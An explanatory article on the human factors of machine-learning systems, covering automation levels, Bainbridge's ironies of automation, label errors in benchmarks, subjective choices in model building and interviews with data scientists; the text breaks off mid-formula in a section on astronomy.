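# Human factors of machine-learning systems: data, autonomy and human oversight

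## What is human factors, and how does a learning system differ from earlier automation?

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study and design of systems around the abilities, limits and well-being of the people in them. Its practitioners come mostly from psychology and engineering, and they work on cockpits, control rooms, hospital equipment, cars and software. Part of their work now concerns machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. The discipline developed around older, rule-following machines, and much of its knowledge about supervising automatic equipment comes from the pilots and plant operators who worked with them.

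*The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) recounts an early human factors case. In 1943 the US Army Air Forces wanted to know why pilots of several aircraft, including the B-17 bomber, kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps (the hinged parts of the wing that add lift at low speed). They asked Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, to investigate. He found that the wheel and flap controls sat side by side, and that in most of these aircraft they were identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. Chapanis concluded that the "pilot errors" were errors of cockpit design. As a quick fix, the wheel control was fitted with a small rubber-tyred wheel and the flap control with a small wedge, so that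 pilots could tell them apart by touch. According to Roscoe, crews of the modified planes stopped retracting their wheels after landing.

Roscoe wrote largely from recollection and gives no accident counts. A profile of Chapanis by the Association for Psychological Science describes B-17s crashing on landing, while Roscoe describes the wheels folding up after landing. Both accounts agree that the switches were identical and next to each other, though. The C-47 is a good comparison because it flew in the same war but didn't have the confusing layout, and its pilots didn't make the error.

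### Dividing the work

A pilot with a better-designed lever still flies the aircraft. Once a machine can do some of the flying, the designer must also decide which tasks to give the person and which to give the machine. This decision is called function allocation, and Roscoe puts it first among the concerns of his profession.

The best-known early answer to how people and machines should divide work is a list in Fitts (1951), *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*. Its editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts, had run the psychology branch at Wright Field. According to the list, people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force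 smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, and handling many operations at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Some entries are now out of date, such as pattern recognition, which was listed as a human strength but is now a routine use of machine learning.

The Fitts list assigns each task wholly to either the person or the machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) deals with a job that is hard to divide this way, the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It includes a scale of ten levels of automation. At level one the person does everything. Over the next three levels the computer offers a set of options, then a shorter set, then a single suggestion. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves,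 and at level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels seven to nine the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in how much it reports afterwards. At level ten it acts without reference to the person.

The step from level five to level six changes what happens when a supervisor is inattentive, even though it looks small on paper. At level five the work stops and somebody notices, while at level six everything goes through.

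A single scale cannot describe a system that does a great deal of one kind of work and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. For example, the collision-avoidance equipment in an airliner detects nearby aircraft and computes their paths with no help from the crew, so the first two stages are highly automated. At the third stage, it gives the pilots a strong recommendation to climb or descend. In most airliners the pilots then perform the manoeuvre themselves, so the fourth stage has little or no automation.

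The model gives designers criteria for choosing a level of automation, but no formula. Designers first weigh the effects on the person (mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill), then the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Middle levels were attractive because they might keep the operator involved. For that reason, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study in *Ergonomics*, explored them on a dynamic control task, as an alternative to the older habit of giving each task either to the human or to the machine. All of this work assumes, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The fullest argument for this premise had been published seventeen years before they wrote.

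### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, took most of the material for *Ironies of Automation* (1983) from process plants, where operators monitor continuous industrial processes, and some from flight decks.

Bainbridge begins with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. She notes that designers' own errors can also be a major source of operating problems. Nor can the designer remove the operator completely, because the operator is left with the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them. They consist of checking that the automatic system is working correctly and stepping in, or calling a more experienced colleague, when it is not.

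Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new setting. Experienced operators did it smoothly with the fewest possible actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing back and forth around the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may now perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge decays in a similar way, because people easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. When a takeover becomes necessary, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so operators need more skill than usual even though they have lost some of it. The people monitoring plants in Bainbridge's day were former manual operators, and she worried that their successors would never acquire the skills the plants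 still relied on.

Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for this, and must either act quickly on little information or act slowly on more.

The operator's remaining task is to monitor the automated plant. Bainbridge cites vigilance research, going back to Norman Mackworth's work of 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Roscoe describes the opposite arrangement, in which machines monitor people because people are poor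 at keeping watch, as a once radical idea that became a cornerstone of system design.

Even a perfectly attentive supervisor would face what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the supervisor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the reason for using a computer was that human judgement fell short, it is unclear how far the supervisor's judgement can be trusted.

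She recommends that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is not possible, practise on a simulator. She also recommends teaching them general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Automatic systems should, she argues, fail obviously, since a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wants the computer to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She calls it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they seldom need anyone to intervene.

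Bainbridge reasons from other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, and she hedges where they provide no evidence. She accepts that more automation is sometimes better. In one study she cites, people did better with manual control when they had a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. The kind of job she describes was already common. In the same year, the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reported fifteen years of growth in jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do.

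Such a supervisor needs what researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. This three-part definition comes from Mica Endsley, an American human factors engineer who later wrote a set of ironies of AI to follow Bainbridge's. For example, a pilot perceives that a fuel reading is falling, understands that a tank is leaking, and projects that the aircraft will not reach its destination. To infer the leak from the reading, the pilot also needs a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works and what it will do next. People build a mental model over months of use but must maintain situation awareness from minute to minute. Researchers describe a supervisor who has lost the awareness or skill needed to take over as "out of the loop".

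Automation bias is a different problem. It is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, and it can affect even alert, skilled people. For example, a nurse may see that a patient looks very ill but still trust a monitor showing normal readings. All of these problems affect human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and has the ability and authority to correct, override or stop it. Bainbridge's argument is about that ability rather than the authority, which an employer can grant in a job description.

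### How a learning system is made

The automatic controls that Bainbridge had in mind followed rules that engineers had written. A typical autopilot function, in simplified form, holds an aircraft at a set altitude by comparing the measured altitude with the one the pilot selected. If the aircraft is low, the autopilot raises the nose by an amount that depends on the gap and how fast it is closing. If the sensors disagree, the autopilot disconnects and sounds a warning. An engineer can go through such rules line by line, and a pilot can learn from a manual what the equipment will do.

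Suppose an airport wants a camera system to spot debris on its runways. Nobody can write a rule, based on the brightness of individual pixels, that separates a loose bolt from a patch of wet tarmac, so the developers use supervised learning. They collect, say, 10,000 photographs of runways, and people give each one a label, "debris" or "clear", which is the answer the model should learn to give. Who labels the photographs, and how they handle doubtful ones, affects the result. The developers set 2,000 photographs aside and train the model on the other 8,000.

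The model itself is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. At the start the weights are more or less random, and so are the answers. Training consists of feeding in photographs, measuring how far the outputs lie from the labels, and nudging every weight in the direction that makes the error smaller, over and over. In symbols, training looks for the weights *w* that minimise the average error over the *n* training examples:

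$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_w(x_i)$ the model's output for that photograph, and $L$ a measure of how wrong the output is. The expression has no term for bolts, tarmac or safety, so the model learns about them only insofar as doing so lowers the error on those 8,000 photographs.

The 2,000 photographs set aside serve as a held-out test. The model has not trained on them, so its score shows whether it has learned a general pattern or only memorised its training photographs. However, if 40 of the 2,000 contain debris, a model that always answers "clear" is right 98 per cent of the time but never detects debris. The test also covers only photographs like those the developers collected. If they took all of them in summer, a high score is no evidence that the model works in snow.

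Developers first train the large language models behind current chatbots in a similar way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks that a program can score.

For a supervisor, the first difference is that a learning system, unlike the autopilot, has no rules to read. The developers can print out every weight, but millions of numbers do not explain the system's decisions, and methods for extracting an explanation are still partial. Bainbridge's operator could not follow the computer in real time, but an engineer could at least go back to the rules afterwards and see what it should have done. She advised having the computer decide by methods that a person can follow, which is much harder when nobody, including the developers, can state the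 method.

The behaviour of a learning system also depends on its data, which makes it hard to predict which inputs it will fail on. A model may handle thousands of photographs correctly and then fail on one that looks almost the same to a person. Engineers use the term brittleness for failure on inputs that differ, sometimes only slightly, from those in the training data. An unchanged model can also start making errors because of concept drift, a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the correct outputs. For example, if the airport changes its rules to count as debris a kind of rubber fragment it used to ignore, the model's old answers for those fragments immediately become wrong.

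The model itself may also change, although most models do not learn while in use, and their weights stay fixed until the developer installs a newly trained version. An update that raises the average score can still cause errors on cases that the old version got right. Autopilots are updated too, but their makers can list the rules they changed. Retraining may shift every weight a little, and the supervisor's mental model, built up over months with the old version, may then be wrong in places that the release notes do not cover.

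Whether a system learns is separate from how autonomous it is. Automation is a machine carrying out a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. A model that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray for a radiologist has learned a great deal but has almost no autonomy. The control system for a group of lifts assigns cars to floors all day without anyone directing it, and it can do this using only written rules. Sheridan and Verplank's upper levels describe autonomy and do not specify whether the computer follows rules or a trained model.

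A system can also combine the two. A software agent built on a language model receives a goal, then repeatedly chooses and carries out its next step. Its supervisor has to keep up with a series of actions that nobody individually ordered, and cannot look up the reason for any of them in a set of written rules.

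## Which human decisions enter a system through its data?

Developers who train a model decide much of how it will behave, even though they write no rules for it. They choose which data to collect, how to label them, which records to discard and what to treat as a good result. "Data-related human factors" is a convenient term for these choices and for the errors and limits of the people who make them.

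Mary Cummings, an engineer who ran Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, describes three sources of human bias in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023). People may curate the data badly, for example by taking an unrepresentative sample or labelling it wrongly. They may make questionable choices of algorithm and settings. They may also misread the resulting statistics. She notes that unrepresentative samples are a well-established problem, but there is much less research on how the handling of a data set affects the outcome.

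### Collecting the data

Ergonomists were concerned about large data sets some years before the current systems arrived. Colin Drury, of the University at Buffalo, gave an annual lecture to the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, published in *Ergonomics* as *Human factors/ergonomics implications of big data analytics* (2015). He saw three issues for the discipline: big data analytics relies on correlation instead of hypotheses and theory, it raises ethical questions, and human factors could help present data visually.

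The point about correlation matters as soon as data is collected. A researcher who starts from a theory has to say what matters before measuring it, whereas an analyst who starts from existing data can find patterns only in what somebody has already recorded, often for another purpose. A hospital's billing records, for example, show which treatments patients received but not which ones they needed and went without, so a model trained on those records to predict need will actually predict billing.

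In *A Human Factors Engineering Education Perspective on Data Science*, a paper written mainly for educators, Hannon, Rantanen and colleagues (2019) argue that machine-learning projects often go ahead because data are available, without anyone establishing a need. Human factors engineers, by contrast, learn to automate a task when safety or efficiency requires it. The paper also urges developers to ask whether the data represent the people the system will serve and the situations it will meet later. Outsiders can check this only if the developers wrote down what they did. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, guidance from a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies, asks developers to document for users, buyers and collaborators how they collected the data.

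### What counts as a label

Online shops use recommender systems to suggest products. Hannon and colleagues describe a common type, collaborative filtering, which finds customers who made similar choices and uses one customer's purchases to predict what another will want. Practitioners call the purchase records the "ground truth", but somebody must first decide what counts as a purchase. Much can depend on whether a returned item counts, a question Hannon and colleagues raise but do not work through.

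Suppose Ana bought a tent, boots and a hat, and returned the boots and the hat. Ben bought a tent and a stove. Cal bought boots, a hat and a scarf. The system stores each customer as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per product, and a common way to compare two lists *A* and *B* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

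If returned items count as purchases, Ana shares one product with Ben and two with Cal. Her similarity is 1/√6, or 0.41, to Ben and 2/3, or 0.67, to Cal, so the system suggests Cal's scarf. If returned items do not count, Ana's list contains only the tent. Her similarity to Ben rises to 0.71 and that to Cal falls to zero, so the system suggests a stove. The developers could also record a return as −1, to indicate dislike. Ana's similarity to Cal then becomes −0.67, and the system might avoid suggesting scarves to her.

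Developers can't calculate which version is right. Ana may have returned the boots because they pinched, in which case she still wants boots. A shop that wants to predict sales might count returned items, while one that pays for return postage might not. The held-out test won't reveal a poor choice either, because the developers label the test records by the same rule as the training records, so a model that learned to count returns will score well even if counting them was a mistake.

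Developers can train a neural network, a function made of layers of weighted sums, with labels, as with the runway photographs, or without them. Hannon and colleagues' description of neural networks as a popular type of unsupervised learning, meaning learning without labels, is therefore misleading. To train a network without labels, developers might have it compress each photograph into a short string of numbers and rebuild the photograph from it. The error is then the difference between the rebuilt picture and the original, so nobody has to say what the picture shows. Hannon and colleagues' own account of training, which adjusts the weights by the difference between the output and the desired outcome, fits training with labels best. Training without labels saves annotators the work of attaching them, but developers still choose the photographs and which error to reduce.

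### Annotators and their disagreements

The label on a photograph depends on what an annotator sees in it, and annotators often disagree. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. A program first compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged the examples where the two conflicted most. The researchers then showed flagged examples to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five workers saw each example and chose between the original label, the label the model predicted, both and neither. If fewer than three of the five supported the original label, the researchers counted it as an error.

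On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. Northcutt and colleagues used this to estimate an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent across the ten collections (Cummings gives the figure as 3.4). The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 per cent for QuickDraw, a set of about 50 million sketches.

"Error" covers several situations here. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand categories that was for years a standard test of image recognition. Of the 50,000 photographs in its validation set, 2,916 failed the check. For 1,428 of these, most workers preferred the model's suggested label to the original. For 597, most said that both labels applied, and for 293, that neither did. The workers reached no majority on the other 598. A photograph that shows two of the listed objects counts as an error only because ImageNet's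 designers allowed one label per picture.

Experts disagreed as well. Northcutt and colleagues had at least two experts review each of 1,934 ImageNet photographs. The experts looked up unfamiliar categories and spent 67 seconds per photograph, compared with five for the Mechanical Turk workers, yet they initially agreed on only 77 per cent of the photographs. They also judged 16 per cent of the photographs that the program had not flagged to be mislabelled, which led Northcutt and colleagues to put ImageNet's true error rate closer to 20 per cent than to 6. In more than half of those unflagged errors, however, both labels applied, so much of the increase results from the rule of one label per picture.

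The program in this study flagged the photographs for annotators to check. This saved them from checking about nine-tenths of ImageNet, but they never saw the errors there. The two labels they were shown may also have influenced their answers. For the flagged photographs that both groups judged, workers accepted the model's suggestion as the correct label 25 per cent of the time and experts 18 per cent, while experts more often answered "neither". Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts knew of a better label than the two on the screen.

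In some projects, a model proposes every label and a person only approves it. This exposes annotators to automation bias. If they approve too readily, a test built from those labels measures how well a new model agrees with the one that proposed them. Fatigue is another likely source of error. An annotator who searches thousands of similar pictures for a rare fault does much the same work as the plant monitors Bainbridge describes, although the annotator can take breaks.

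### What label errors do to a test

Take a test with two classes and a model whose true accuracy is *a*. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of whether the model gets that example right. The model's answer matches the label either when both are right or when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With *a* = 0.98 and *e* = 0.034, *m* is 0.9467 + 0.0007, or about 0.947. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time therefore scores 94.7 per cent, and its error rate appears to be more than 5 per cent when it is actually 2 per cent.

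Errors of this kind lower the scores of good models without changing their order. The formula is equivalent to *m* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*, which rises with *a* as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Two models that are truly one point apart will score 0.93 points apart on average, so the worse one can come out ahead only by chance in a small test.

Label errors can reverse the ranking of two models when one reproduces the annotators' mistakes more often than the other. In a hypothetical two-class test of 10,000 photographs, 340 have wrong labels. Model A is right on 9,470 of the correctly labelled photographs and gives the same wrong answer as the annotators on 200 of the mislabelled ones. Model B is right on 9,510 and repeats only 40 of the mistakes. A scores 96.7 per cent on the test and B scores 95.5, but their true accuracies are 96.1 and 98.1 per cent. A model can learn to repeat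 such mistakes if annotators made the same systematic ones in its training data, such as calling one breed of dog by the name of another.

Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 existing ImageNet models. Correcting the labels hardly changed the models' ranking over the whole test set. They then scored the models only on the photographs whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

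To see how common errors would have to be to affect the overall ranking of models, the researchers removed correctly labelled photographs at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. Initially, 2.9 per cent of the photographs had a wrong label with a clear correction. When the share reached about 9 per cent, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a similar reversal occurred when the share rose by about five percentage points.

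These results depend partly on how the researchers found the errors. For ImageNet, the suggested corrections came from a ResNet-50, so they may have favoured models of the same family. Northcutt and colleagues also do not establish why the larger models did worse on the corrected photographs. Still, developers whose labels are less accurate than ImageNet's have reason, given this result, to correct the test set before using it to choose a model.

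### Cleaning and tuning

Even with correct labels, developers must make many choices before they have a model. To examine these choices, Cummings and Li (2019), in *Machine Learning Tools for Informing Transportation Technology and Policy*, carried out two analyses of crash records and noted each point where they had to use their own judgement. One analysis was meant to identify the road design features that contribute most to serious crashes, and the other dealt with pedestrian deaths. For each, they built a logistic regression model, which is fairly simple and gives every feature a single weight, and a neural network, which can capture more complicated relations but is harder to interpret.

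The road data covered 968,371 crashes from California and Washington. Cummings and Li kept 16 of the 248 available features and dropped 53,481 records as invalid or too incomplete. Another 660,675 records had gaps, which they filled with estimates from similar crashes. The decision to estimate missing values therefore affected more than two-thirds of the 914,890 records they kept. They checked the distribution of each feature and found that cleaning had changed some of them, including the speed limit.

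Only 2.62 per cent of the crashes killed or severely injured a driver, so overall accuracy is as poor a guide here as in the runway test. The logistic regression produces a probability for each crash, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a crash counts as severe. Cummings and Li set it at 0.0234, near the point where overall accuracy equals the share of severe crashes detected. At that threshold, the model classified 73 per cent of all crashes correctly and detected 71 per cent of the severe ones. Out of every 10,000 crashes, it would detect about 186 severe ones, miss 76 and raise some 2,660 false alarms.

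A threshold carries a judgement about costs, whether or not anyone intends it. If missing a severe crash costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, it pays to flag a crash whose probability *p* of being severe satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

Cummings and Li chose a threshold of 0.0234 to balance two rates. That threshold is the best choice only if a missed severe crash is about 42 times as bad as a false alarm, and a road authority that weighed the harm of each kind of error might well have picked another number.

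Developers also decide when to stop training. A network that trains for too long can memorise its examples and do worse on new ones, so Hannon and colleagues advise watching the score on the test data throughout. Following this advice literally would spoil the test, because a developer who stops when the test score peaks has fitted the model to the test data. Cummings and Li split their data more safely, training their networks on 68 per cent of the records, using 12 per cent to guard against memorising, and keeping 20 per cent for a single test at the end.

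Their 2019 report lists eleven points of subjective judgement. The journal version, *Subjectivity in the Creation of Machine Learning Models* (Cummings and Li, 2021), lists twelve, and Cummings's 2023 article puts the number at ten or more. The number depends on how finely one divides the work. Besides the choices described above, the 2019 list includes the number of neurons in the network, the level of statistical significance and the cut-off between important and unimportant features.

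### Reading the result

Someone then has to interpret the model. Logistic regression is fairly direct to interpret, but a neural network spreads a feature's influence over many weights, so Cummings and Li tried four methods that were common on machine-learning discussion boards. The first removes a feature, retrains the network and records the loss of accuracy. The second averages each feature's weight over ten very simple networks. The third divides that average by its standard deviation, so that features with unstable weights count for less. The fourth multiplies the third method's result by the loss of accuracy from the first. The table ranks six of the sixteen features in the driver data, with a dash for a negligible contribution.

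| Feature | Logistic regression | Network: accuracy lost | Network: average weight | Network: weight ÷ deviation | Network: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver sobriety | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Length of uniform road section | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Daily traffic | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | – |
| Left shoulder width | 6 | 14 | 5 | 10 | – |
| Urban or rural | 8 | 15 | 7 | 4 | – |

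Vehicle type and sobriety rank near the top in all five columns, but the question was about features of the road, and neither is one. The width of the left shoulder was statistically significant in the logistic regression, yet the network became more accurate without it. Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. If two features carry much the same information, as the widths of the left and right shoulders might, removing one reduces accuracy only slightly because the other still provides that information. A careful analyst would know this, but someone given only one column could not tell that the others differ.

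A master's student, a junior machine-learning engineer and Cummings herself then interpreted the table. The student and the engineer both named road section length, vehicle type and sobriety as the most important features. Cummings accepted vehicle type and sobriety but thought the models too inaccurate to support any other conclusion, including that section length mattered.

The pedestrian analysis had far less data, only 310 usable records with 26 deaths. Logistic regression ranked the speed limit first. Three of the four network methods ranked it twelfth, third and sixth, and the fourth did not rank it. The student left it off the list of important features. Cummings trusted the simpler model, whose result matched earlier research, and recommended work on speed limits and on the age of pedestrians. *Machine Learning Tools for Informing Transportation Technology Design* (Cummings, 2021),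 a set of slides on the same project, gives results for the same number of records and deaths but with 18 features instead of 16. There every method ranked the speed limit first or second. The two extra features may not be the cause, because other settings may also have changed, but a highway engineer would have drawn quite different advice from the network results in the two versions.

The study provides little evidence about practitioners in general, because it had only three readers, one of whom had designed it, and its models were weak to begin with. It shows that reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions, but not how often they do in practice. In *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection*, Chen and Cummings studied one of these choices, model selection, with 33 participants and three large language models. They describe the effect of modellers' preferences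 on that choice as largely unexplored.

Data scientists also find it hard to judge whether to trust a deep-learning model (a network of many layers) beyond its accuracy figures. One reason, according to *Developing Confidence in Machine Learning Results* (2023), is that these networks form their own internal features. People outside the field may trust a model for poor reasons. *An active human role is essential in big data-led decisions* cites research in which irrelevant brain science made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts, and suggests that the size and complexity of big data could have the same effect on decision makers. If officials treat a recommendation as the output of an infallible machine, it will be harder for people to appeal against it.

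### When the data no longer match the world

The choices discussed so far concern past data, but a model may be used in conditions that differ from those in which the data was collected. Hannon and colleagues give the example of a model trained and tested on pictures from high-resolution cameras and then used on pictures from low-resolution phone cameras. Suppose its task is to find cracks in concrete. In the training pictures, a hairline crack is a sharp dark line several pixels wide, and the model learns to detect such lines. In a phone picture, the same crack is a faint smudge, and the model may miss it. The held-out test would not reveal this problem because its pictures came from the same high-resolution cameras. Developers can add phone pictures to the training data or blur some of the sharp ones, but only if someone has told them what equipment the inspectors use.

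A mismatch of cameras alters $p(x)$, the mix of inputs *x* that the model receives, but leaves the correct answers the same, since a cracked wall is cracked whatever the camera. Concept drift changes the correct answers by altering $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each answer *y* given the input. Cummings imagines a system that relies on old images to classify buildings and labels a school as a weapons facility. If the building became a school after the developers collected their images, the label was once right, and even a perfect photograph would not prevent the error. Someone has to keep the data up to date and watch for drift after release.

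Google Flu Trends is a real case of a learned relation that stopped holding. It estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Around the peak of the 2012–13 season, its estimate was nearly double the official one, perhaps because alarming news reports had led many healthy people to search for flu. The system relied on the kind of correlation that concerned Drury, with no theory of when searches would stop tracking illness.

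A system can also influence the data it is later trained on. Hannon and colleagues ask how people and organisations might adapt to an algorithm's output. If the camping shop's system suggests a stove to everyone who buys a tent, for example, more tent buyers will buy stoves. Next year's records will then show a stronger link between tents and stoves, and a model retrained on them will suggest stoves with more confidence, although the shop's own suggestions caused part of that link.

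## What do the people who build these systems struggle with, and which tools would help them?

Cummings and Li noted the judgements they made while building models. Human factors researchers more often study other people at work, as Chapanis did with pilots, and they can study data scientists in the same way, as users of tools. Baweja, Fallon and Jefferson (2023), in *Opportunities for human factors in machine learning*, did this at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State.

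They interviewed eleven data scientists, ten of whom had five years' experience or less. Each participant chose one real project, which in all but one case involved a neural network, and the interviewer went through it three times. First the participant divided the project into five to seven steps. Then the two discussed how long each step took and which tools the participant used. On the last pass, the interviewer asked where help would have been most welcome, which parts were monotonous, how the participant noticed that something was wrong, and what a novice might have done differently.

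Baweja and colleagues derived a general workflow from the eleven accounts. Data scientists collect or generate data, prepare them, select a type of model, and then build, optimise and evaluate the model. Some participants began by searching the literature, and a few ended by explaining the model's results. Many moved back and forth between steps, for example to try another approach after a poor result.

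### Difficulties at each step

Most problems in collecting data were specific to one field, such as working out how far away a sensor could detect a radio signal. Participants' more general complaints began with data preparation. They often received data from scientists in another field, in formats that suited those scientists but not the model. One participant usually expected preparation to take 10 to 20 per cent of a project, but estimated that getting from running the simulation to having usable data took perhaps half. Cleaning could also introduce errors, such as invalid values, and participants found it hard to see how each choice affected the data. Baweja and colleagues recommend involving data scientists before data collection begins. Where the data already exist, human factors researchers could help write a template listing what a data scientist needs to know about them.

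Participants chose a model by reading earlier research, examining their data, or both. Those who had been novices at the time thought they might have tried other designs if they had known of them. Baweja and colleagues propose that human factors researchers find out what guidance novices need and that data scientists build the tools to provide it. Some novices wanted a second data scientist to discuss ideas with and check their code.

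To build a model, a data scientist needs a working environment with the right versions of the right software packages. Published papers often name the packages without the versions, and old code may not run on newer versions. Docker files, which are meant to rebuild an environment automatically, sometimes break. Many participants had learned on the job to use graphics processors, which do most of the calculation in training a model. The recommendations are formal training in high-performance computing and joint work on tools that record environments.

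Participants most often wanted help with hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training. One is the learning rate η, which controls how far each training step moves the weights:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

In a model with a single weight *w* and the error *L* = *w*², which is lowest at zero, each training step multiplies the weight by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the weight shrinks by a fifth at every step. With η = 1.1, it overshoots zero and ends up further away each time, and with η = 0.0001, it needs more than 11,000 steps to cover nine-tenths of the distance to zero. In a real network, nobody knows the good range in advance, and the learning rate is one of many settings. One participant had not tried a low enough learning rate, and accuracy rose by 10 per cent when the team corrected this.

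Participants could not tell when they had finished tuning, so many continued for as long as the schedule allowed. They also had trouble recording the hundreds of combinations of settings they tried, and other people's papers often left out the ranges explored. Some trusted their own results only because published work had reached similar accuracy. Baweja and colleagues recommend a detailed study of how people tune models, user tests of existing tools, and agreed procedures for exploring and recording settings.

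During evaluation, participants wanted to know why a model was accurate. One found that an image classifier might be using blurriness to recognise a class, because some of the original pictures were blurrier than others. Baweja and colleagues therefore want explanations designed for data scientists as well as end users. Participants also needed to know the subject, since a model of a physical process can score well while breaking physical laws. Almost all participants were experts in the subject or worked with one.

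### What eleven interviews can show

A small set of interviews can reveal a common difficulty without measuring how common it is. If a difficulty affects a share *p* of data scientists, and everyone affected would mention it, the chance of hearing about it at least once in *n* independent interviews is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If eleven participants are sampled independently, the chance that at least one has a given difficulty is 91 per cent when it affects one data scientist in five and 43 per cent when it affects one in twenty. These participants were not sampled independently, because they shared an employer and the researchers found them through professional networks. A habit of one laboratory could therefore look like a feature of the profession. Baweja and colleagues acknowledge the single employer, the participants' short experience and the focus on neural networks in applied research.

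The recommendations have weaker support than the findings about difficulties. The researchers set out to ask how human factors could contribute, and they did not test any of their proposals.

Two interview studies of automated machine learning (AutoML), software that selects and tunes models, also support the complaint about data preparation. Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML tools at work, in fields including finance, health care and retail. On average, they spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80 per cent of the preparation tasks by hand. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, interviewed 29 analysts and managers, who often had to combine several data sources before any modelling tool was useful.

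### Pitfalls in astronomy

Astronomers have more data than they can inspect. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California, generates about a million alerts a night. In *Human Factors for Machine Learning in Astronomy*, Wenskovitch and Jaodand (2023) describe pitfalls from their own experience. Wenskovitch works at the laboratory where Baweja and colleagues did their interviews, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

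They report that astronomers' courses do not teach enough machine learning, statistics or software engineering. Researchers may then stick to familiar methods that are poorly suited to new data. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are popular and quick to train, but they handle uncertain labels poorly. Other researchers adopt the latest technique without validating it. Reproducibility also suffers. Teams searching the same survey for periodically varying objects can report very different counts because they use different search algorithms or detection thresholds.

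A further pitfall arises when astronomers train a model on an older survey and apply it to a more sensitive one. Older telescopes mainly saw bright objects, so the training data contain too few faint ones. Bayes' rule shows the effect on a choice between types *A* and *B*, given an observation *x*:

$$\frac{p(B\mid x)}{p(A\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid B)}{p(x\mid A)}\times\frac{p(B)}{p(A)}$$

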